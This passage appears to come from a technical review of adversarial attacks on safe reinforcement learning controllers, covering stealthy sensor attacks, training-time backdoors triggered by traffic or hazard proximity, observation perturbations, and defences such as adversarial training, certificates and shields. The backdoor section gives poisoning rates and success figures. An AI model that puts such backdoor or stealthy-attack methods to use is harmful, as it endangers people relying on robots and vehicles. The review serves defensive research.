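A probability model makes sense for wind but not for an attacker, who can choose an unlikely sensor reading on purpose. *AST-SafeSec* (2023) combines the two cases by adding a malicious attack to a vehicle's random sensor faults and looking for the most likely path to an accident. This search can reveal attacks that succeed only when a fault occurs at the same time.

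In *Stealthy attacks formalized as STL formulas for Falsification of CPS Security*, Chandratre, Hernandez Acosta and colleagues (2023) use falsification to find attacks directly. They write one formula for whether an attack would escape detection and another for its effect on the system, then use a falsifier to search for violations. They tested this on a simulated inverted pendulum and a drone. The method doesn't require knowledge of the system's dynamics or algorithms, but it assumes the system has a feedback controller and an anomaly detector.

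### Backdoors planted during training

Attackers can also use temporal logic to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a policy learns in training and shows only when a trigger appears. In *Backdoor Attacks on Safe Reinforcement Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, Jiang, Liu and Kong replace the victim's reward near unsafe regions with the score of a reversed formula, so that the victim learns to avoid its goal and break its safety condition there. The trigger can be a false acceleration reading or the robot's approach to a hazard, and the approach trigger requires no tampering after training. When the attacker altered 2% of the training steps and could also replace the victim's actions during training, the approach trigger led to violations in 51% of runs on a navigation task and 99% on a box-pushing task. In *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL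 Agents*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2025) use formulas to specify the trigger instead of the victim's safety rule. In one example, the victim suddenly turns left when two cars overtake it at the same time. With 10% of the training data poisoned, this trigger stopped the victim from completing its journey in every test run. Without extra training examples of similar but harmless traffic, a single overtaking car could set off the same turn.

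## What protects a policy, and how well

An observation attack does harm only by changing the victim's actions, so an attacker can do little harm if small changes in the input barely affect those actions. Liu and colleagues used this idea to derive an upper limit on the safety cost an attacker can cause.

### A limit based on sensitivity

Their limit depends on a constant L, the victim's sensitivity to its input. When the observation moves by some distance, the probability of any given set of actions changes by at most L times that distance. If the attacker perturbs only the current step, the extra expected cost is at most

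2Lε(p_s C_m + γC_m / (1 − γ)),

where C_m is the maximum cost of one step and p_s is the probability of entering an unsafe state on the next step under the most dangerous action. The p_s term covers the next step, and the other term covers everything after it.

Liu and colleagues sensibly conclude that a robot should keep its distance from unsafe states, but their formula barely supports this advice. Their experiments used γ = 0.995, so with C_m = 1 the term for later cost is 199, while p_s can't exceed 1. Moving the robot from the edge of danger to complete safety would therefore lower the limit by only 0.5%. The later term is so large because the proof allows for a violation at every future step, wherever the robot goes next.

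If the attacker perturbs every step of a victim that meets the cost limit κ, the expected cost is at most

κ + 2LεC_m (1/(1 − γ) + 4γLε/(1 − γ)²)(maxₛ p_s + γ/(1 − γ)).

With the same values of γ and C_m, no policy can have a discounted cost above 200. Even with κ = 0, the formula gives 200 when Lε is about 0.0013, so it guarantees nothing against a stronger attacker. For a policy that draws its actions from a Gaussian distribution, this value of Lε corresponds to shifting the mean action by 0.3% of its standard deviation.

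Liu and colleagues call the limit tight because the extra cost vanishes when either ε or L is zero, but the limit could still be far too high at all other values. It also doesn't apply to a DQN, because a DQN switches completely from one action to another at some threshold, and no finite L can describe that.

In experiments with soft actor-critic, Liu and colleagues did not find that more random policies were safer. The formula suggests they should be, because their action probabilities change less when the input changes. On Car-Run, the most random victims had an average cost of 168 under the maximum-cost attack, compared with 42 for the least random. The least random victims also earned less reward without an attack, so their cost may have been lower because they drove more slowly.

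### A limit that one measurement in nine exceeded

Fan and colleagues derived a similar limit for their formula-mining attack. It covers a single step and applies to the robustness score instead of the safety cost. The limit is the size of the perturbation multiplied by three constants, which measure how strongly the action responds to the observation, the next state to the action, and the score to the state. For PointCircle, they estimated these constants as 0.677, 5.39 and 1, so a perturbation of 0.1 could change the score by at most 0.365. Allowing for errors in the mined formula raised the limit to 0.394.

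In a test on 1,000 perturbed samples, 89.1% of the measured changes were within the limit. Fan and colleagues attribute the rest to numerical approximation and describe the result as strong support for the theory. But a valid upper limit has no exceptions, so at least one constant was too low or one of the assumptions was false. Estimating such constants from samples tends to make them too low, because a sample usually misses the steepest response.

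The constant for the score is probably not the problem. In PointCircle, moving the robot 10 centimetres towards a wall reduces its clearance by 10 centimetres, so a value of 1 is correct for a single state. The other two constants are more doubtful. A policy's actions might change only slightly with its input in most places but sharply near a wall.

The paper also gives two perturbation sizes for this test, 0.03 and 0.1. If the samples used 0.03, the limit should have been about 0.14, below the average measured change of 0.21.

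Even a correct limit of 0.394 would be of little use in this task. The walls are one metre from the centre line, so the limit would guarantee safety on the next step only while the robot stayed within about 0.6 metres of that line.

### Retraining the taxi

Since these formulas offer so little protection, a designer has to change the policy and test the result. One approach is adversarial training, which trains the policy while it is under attack. Gross and colleagues retrained their taxi policy for 5,000 episodes while altering "done", the feature that had caused the deadlock in 19% of runs. Afterwards, altering "done" had an impact of 0, but altering any other feature had an impact of 1.

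They conclude that adversarial training can protect against one property attack and make others worse. However, property impact is an absolute difference, so an impact of 1 means the probability went either from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. The paper's impacts could therefore also arise if retraining had left the taxi in a deadlock on every run. Altering "done" might then change nothing, while altering any other feature might free it. To rule this out, we would need to know how often the retrained taxi reaches a deadlock without an attack.

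### Adversarial training against output penalties

Liu and colleagues ran a much larger comparison. In their version of adversarial training, the victim collects all its experience under the maximum-cost or maximum-reward attack and must keep its cost below the limit. The attack budget starts small and grows during training, because a strong attack at the beginning could stop the victim from exploring.

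The alternative is a penalty on changes in the policy's output, adapted from Zhang and colleagues. The victim collects experience without an attack. For each state it visits, the training program computes a false observation and penalises the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the victim's action distributions for the true and false observations. In effect, the penalty reduces the sensitivity L. The original version uses MAD to find the false observation, and Liu and colleagues also tried using their own two attacks.

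Each cell below gives the average return without an attack, followed by the higher of the average safety costs under the maximum-cost and maximum-reward attacks. Training and testing used the same budgets.

| Task | No defence | Penalty, MAD | Penalty, maximum-cost | Adversarial training, maximum-cost | Adversarial training, maximum-reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Run | 561 / 184 | 534 / 14 | 552 / 3.3 | 506 / 0.0 | 498 / 0.0 |
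| Drone-Run | 346 / 79 | 339 / 52 | 223 / 23 | 263 / 13 | 226 / 6.6 |
| Ant-Run | 703 / 121 | 700 / 123 | 383 / 39 | 615 / 5.3 | 596 / 1.6 |
| Car-Circle | 447 / 89 | 436 / 126 | 439 / 91 | 270 / 9.0 | 275 / 2.2 |
| Drone-Circle | 707 / 24 | 600 / 73 | 480 / 55 | 310 / 11 | 358 / 6.8 |
| Ant-Circle | 187 / 81 | 198 / 82 | 0.7 / 0.0 | 122 / 9.0 | 123 / 5.7 |

Adversarial training had the lowest cost on every task except Ant-Circle, where one of the penalties gave a lower cost but produced a robot that earned almost no reward. Training against the maximum-cost attack also reduced the return without an attack, by 10% on Car-Run and by 56% on Drone-Circle. Victims trained with FOCOPS, another safe reinforcement learning method, lost less return. On Car-Circle, adversarial training with the maximum-reward attack cut their cost under that attack from 49 to 0.8 and left their return unchanged at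 about 305. The FOCOPS victims had less return to lose because they started with a lower return than the PPO-Lagrangian ones.

Practising with random noise was no substitute for practising under attack. On Car-Run, victims trained with noise still had a cost of 184.

In theory, a victim that stays within its cost limit under the strongest possible maximum-cost attack is safe under every attack within the same budget. The victims trained against the maximum-cost attack had average costs of 3 or less under that attack, but exceeded the limit of 5 under the maximum-reward attack on five of the six tasks. These results show that the maximum-cost attack, which relies on an imperfect critic, was not the strongest possible, so the guarantee doesn't apply to these victims.

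Liu and colleagues also explain why penalties based on their own attacks can ruin training. The maximum-reward attack looks for observations that lead the victim to take high-reward actions. The penalty then trains the victim to respond to those observations as it does to the true ones, where its actions earn less reward. This discourages the victim from exploring the behaviour it needs to learn. On Drone-Run, the resulting robot did almost nothing, so it had a return of 0.3 and a safety cost of 0.

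### A second test with nearly the opposite result

*Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks* tested the attack learned from safe recordings on defended policies that Liu and colleagues had released. These are the average costs at ε = 0.10.

| Defence | Car-Circle | Drone-Circle | Drone-Run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.8 | 43.2 | 65.6 |
| Training with random noise | 71.9 | 46.7 | 259.2 |
| Adversarial training, maximum-cost | 65.1 | 43.2 | 108.2 |
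| Adversarial training, maximum-reward | 66.6 | 29.1 | 210.3 |
| Penalty, MAD | 56.1 | 15.3 | 28.6 |
| Penalty, maximum-cost | 0.8 | 9.9 | 0.0 |
| Penalty, maximum-reward | 31.3 | 13.8 | Excluded: almost no return |

Here the penalties did better than adversarial training on every task. The penalty based on the maximum-cost attack cut the cost on Car-Circle from 96.8 to 0.8. But the return without an attack again fell sharply, from 1,137 to 553 on Drone-Run.

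The larger test budget is one reason adversarial training did worse. Liu and colleagues trained the cars with ε = 0.05 and the drones with ε = 0.025, so a test at ε = 0.10 used twice the training budget for the cars and four times that for the drones. Adversarial training does nothing to prepare a victim for perturbations that large. But the penalties used the same training budgets, so the larger test budget can't explain why they stayed effective.

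The Drone-Run column also makes adversarial training look worse than it was. A poor substitute policy weakened the attack on the undefended drone, which had a cost of only 66, compared with 108 and 210 for the adversarially trained drones. The same attack caused a cost of 267 when it used the victim's own gradients. The drones also flew for up to 300 steps in this test, compared with 100 in Liu and colleagues' training, so they may have reached unfamiliar states.

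The new study tested one victim per defence and task, while Liu and colleagues averaged over five, so a single low cost in the new study could come from an unusually robust victim. This seems unlikely for the cost of 0.8 on Car-Circle, because Liu and colleagues report an average cost of 91 for the same defence and task under the maximum-cost attack, with a standard deviation of 17. If one of their five victims had averaged a cost near 1, the standard deviation over all episodes would have been at least 45.

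The remaining explanation is a difference between the attacks. The demonstration-guided attack was weak against this victim, causing a cost of 7.5 even with the victim's own gradients. A penalised policy changes its action only slightly at each step, so an attack that predicts one step ahead may find no useful perturbation. An attack that uses a cost critic takes later costs into account, so it can keep pushing the car gradually towards the boundary. This would also fit the poor results for adversarial training, which prepares a victim for particular attacks that didn't include the demonstration-guided one. Testing this explanation would require running both kinds of attack on the same victims with the same budgets.

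### Keeping a wider margin

Staying further from the limit can also protect a victim. On Car-Run, *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks* tested victims trained with FOCOPS, which drove more slowly than the undefended PPO-Lagrangian car. Their returns were between 721 and 794, compared with 853. At budgets up to 0.10, the attack caused no safety cost, even when it used the victims' own gradients. At 0.20, it caused a cost of 29 to 68, compared with 257 for the faster car.

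This protection reduced the return by between 7% and 15%, less than most of the defences above did. It works well on Car-Run because the attack mainly makes the car drive too fast. A car that normally drives 15% below the speed limit stays under the limit even if an attack makes it go 11% faster.

Liu and colleagues' results for the same training method are less encouraging. Their FOCOPS victims earned about 9% less than the PPO-Lagrangian victims on Car-Run, but at ε = 0.05 the maximum-cost attack still raised their average cost from 0 to 27. That is much lower than 184 but still far above the limit of 5. A margin protects the robot only if it is wider than the change an attacker can cause, which again depends on the attack.

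### Spoiling the recordings

An attacker who learns from recordings might do worse if the recordings are misleading. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks* tested five ways of contaminating them before release: adding noise to the observations at two levels, adding noise to the actions, and replacing a quarter or half of the episodes with random behaviour.

On Drone-Circle, contamination reduced the attack's cost in 14 of 15 conditions, to between 15% and 70% of its original value. But it also made the recordings much less useful for their intended purpose. A policy trained to imitate the clean recordings had a return of 740, while policies trained on the contaminated ones had returns between −6 and 387.

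Contamination was unreliable on the other tasks. On Car-Circle, the attack's cost was 0.71 to 1.25 times its original value. On Drone-Run at budgets up to 0.10, it rose by a factor of 2.4 to 25, although the original attack worked so badly there that almost any change might have improved it. Contamination greatly increased the errors in the attacker's model of the environment and in its substitute policy. But on Car-Circle, it improved the constraint score's AUROC, a measure of how well a score separates two groups, from 0.75 to between 0.82 and 0.90. An attacker could also avoid the contamination by using recordings of another safe policy.

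Fan and colleagues propose, but haven't tested, a related defence against formula mining. A designer could write safety rules that are hard to infer, for example by making them depend on hidden variables. This would do little against an attacker who trains a cost critic, because that attacker doesn't need to write the rule down. Such rules might also be harder for the victim to learn.

### Perturbations linked over time

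Most of these attacks can choose a completely new perturbation at every step. Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *TCRL*, consider an attacker whose perturbations change gradually, as a drifting sensor's errors might. If p_t is the perturbation at step t, the attacker must satisfy

‖p_t − p_{t−1}‖ ≤ b_t, where b_t = b_{t−1} + α‖p_{t−1}‖

and α is between 0 and 1. The allowance b_t never shrinks, so the restriction weakens as the attack continues. Each perturbation must also stay within the usual budget, which means that two consecutive ones can differ by at most 2ε in any coordinate. Once the allowance reaches 2ε, the link has no effect. With α = 0.1 and perturbations of size ε, this takes at most 20 steps.

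The method's main defence is a critic for the worst-case safety cost. Unlike an ordinary cost critic, it assumes that the attack will continue after the current step. Its target value is

c + γ max over a′ in Ω(s′) of Q(s′, a′),

where Ω(s′) is the set of actions that the attacker can induce in the next state, as in the model-checking attack. The training program estimates this set by bounding the network's outputs over all permitted observations, so it doesn't have to simulate an attacker. The victim must keep this worst-case cost below its limit. In the lane-and-bridge example, the critic would recognise that the bridge is more dangerous under a continued attack. One printed formula for training the critic has a minimum in place of the maximum, which would make it predict the best case, but this is probably a misprint.

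The method adds two constraints: the victim's rewards must not be too strongly correlated over time, and the spread of recent rewards must not change abruptly. Xu and colleagues intend these to stop an attacker from learning the reward function from past rewards.

The table compares average costs over ten training runs. Xu and colleagues designed the linked attack, and the maximum-cost attack has no link between steps.

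| Task | Linked attack: no defence | Linked attack: adversarial training | Linked attack: TCRL | Maximum-cost attack: adversarial training | Maximum-cost attack: TCRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball-Circle | 75.4 | 25.3 | 3.8 | 8.6 | 15.6 |
| Ball-Run | 241.5 | 29.3 | 1.6 | 4.6 | 6.6 |
| Car-Circle | 2.7 | 2.8 | 2.4 | 2.7 | 7.6 |
| Car-Run | 30.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.7 |

TCRL had the lowest cost under the linked attack on every task, although the differences on Car-Circle were small. Without an attack, its return was 7% to 17% lower than the undefended victims' return. Against the ordinary maximum-cost attack, TCRL did worse than adversarial training on all four tasks.

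The maximum-cost attack did more harm to TCRL on every task than Xu and colleagues' linked attack, which they call the worst case. The linked attack is designed to lower the victim's reward as well as raise its cost, and it gives cost the smaller weight, so it is closer to a reward-focused attack than its name suggests. Against the undefended car on Car-Run, it caused a cost of 31, compared with 282 for the maximum-cost attack.

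One of the Car-Run results is hard to believe. Under the linked attack, the TCRL car had a return of 900 and almost no safety cost. Under the maximum-cost attack, the undefended car had a return of 882 while violating its constraint on most steps. Reward on this task mainly measures distance covered, so the TCRL car seems to have gone further than the undefended car without speeding.

Xu and colleagues also removed each part of the method in turn. Without the worst-case critic, the cost under the linked attack rose on every task, for example from 1.6 to 27.6 on Ball-Run. Without the reward constraints, the return fell on every task, but the cost fell to zero on Ball-Circle and Car-Run and rose only slightly on the other two tasks. The critic therefore provides most of the safety, and the reward constraints mainly preserve the return.

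### Certified safety

A policy that withstands a few attacks may still fail against a stronger one. A certificate is a proof that covers every perturbation within a budget. In *Certifying Safety in Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Perturbation Attacks* (2022), Wu, Sibai and Vorobeychik look for a budget within which no attack can make the policy unsafe. If the policy is unsafe even without an attack, the certified budget is zero.

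Earlier certificates proved either that an attack can't change the victim's action or that the return can't fall below some value. Keeping the action unchanged is stricter than safety requires, since a car can brake slightly earlier without hitting anything. A minimum return doesn't guarantee safety. At the junction, a certificate that the average return stays at 8 or above would permit an attack that sends the robot through traffic, because the shortcut's average is 8.4. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) extends the certificates on return to risk-sensitive measures. The average of the worst 10% of returns, for example, would reveal the shortcut's danger by falling to 0, since the robot gets 0 whenever it collides. But it would also be 0 for waiting, which is perfectly safe.

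Wu, Sibai and Vorobeychik study policies in which one network estimates the robot's state from its observation and a second chooses an action for that state. Their algorithm certifies the two networks separately. It bounds how far a perturbation can move the estimated state, then checks whether any estimate in that range could change the action. Separating them makes the problem easier, but the range may include estimates that no permitted observation can produce, and the certified perturbation budget will then be smaller than the true one.

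The algorithm is based on a tree of possible actions, which grows quickly with the number of steps. If an attacker can induce three different actions at each step, ten steps give 59,049 sequences.

### Shields that read the same sensors

A shield is a program that checks each action before a robot carries it out and replaces any that might break a safety rule. It protects the robot even when the policy is badly wrong, but only if the shield receives accurate information about the robot's state.

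In the corridor, the attacker reports (3, 4) when the true state is (4, 3), and the policy chooses right. A shield with its own reliable position sensor detects that the robot is next to the stairwell and blocks the move. But if the shield relies on the altered observation, it calculates that the robot is on square 3, where moving right is safe, so it allows the move and the robot falls. The supervisor that Meira-Góes and colleagues studied failed in this way when an attacker deleted a sensor reading.

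In the MetaDrive driving test in *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks*, the victim also had a simple shield, a filter that limited the car's speed near a boundary. In the paper's notation, the whole controller, including the filter, receives the altered observation. The attack still made the car break its speed limit, but without a test of the same car with no filter, we can't tell how much harm the filter prevented.

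A shield can allow for false readings if its designer knows the attacker's budget. With ε = 1, a robot that seems to be on square 3 might really be on square 4, so the shield must block moves to the right when the reported square is 3 or higher. The robot can then never fall, whatever the attacker reports. But a robot that starts to the left of a parcel on square 4 can't reach the parcel even when nobody is attacking, because the shield stops the robot on square 3.
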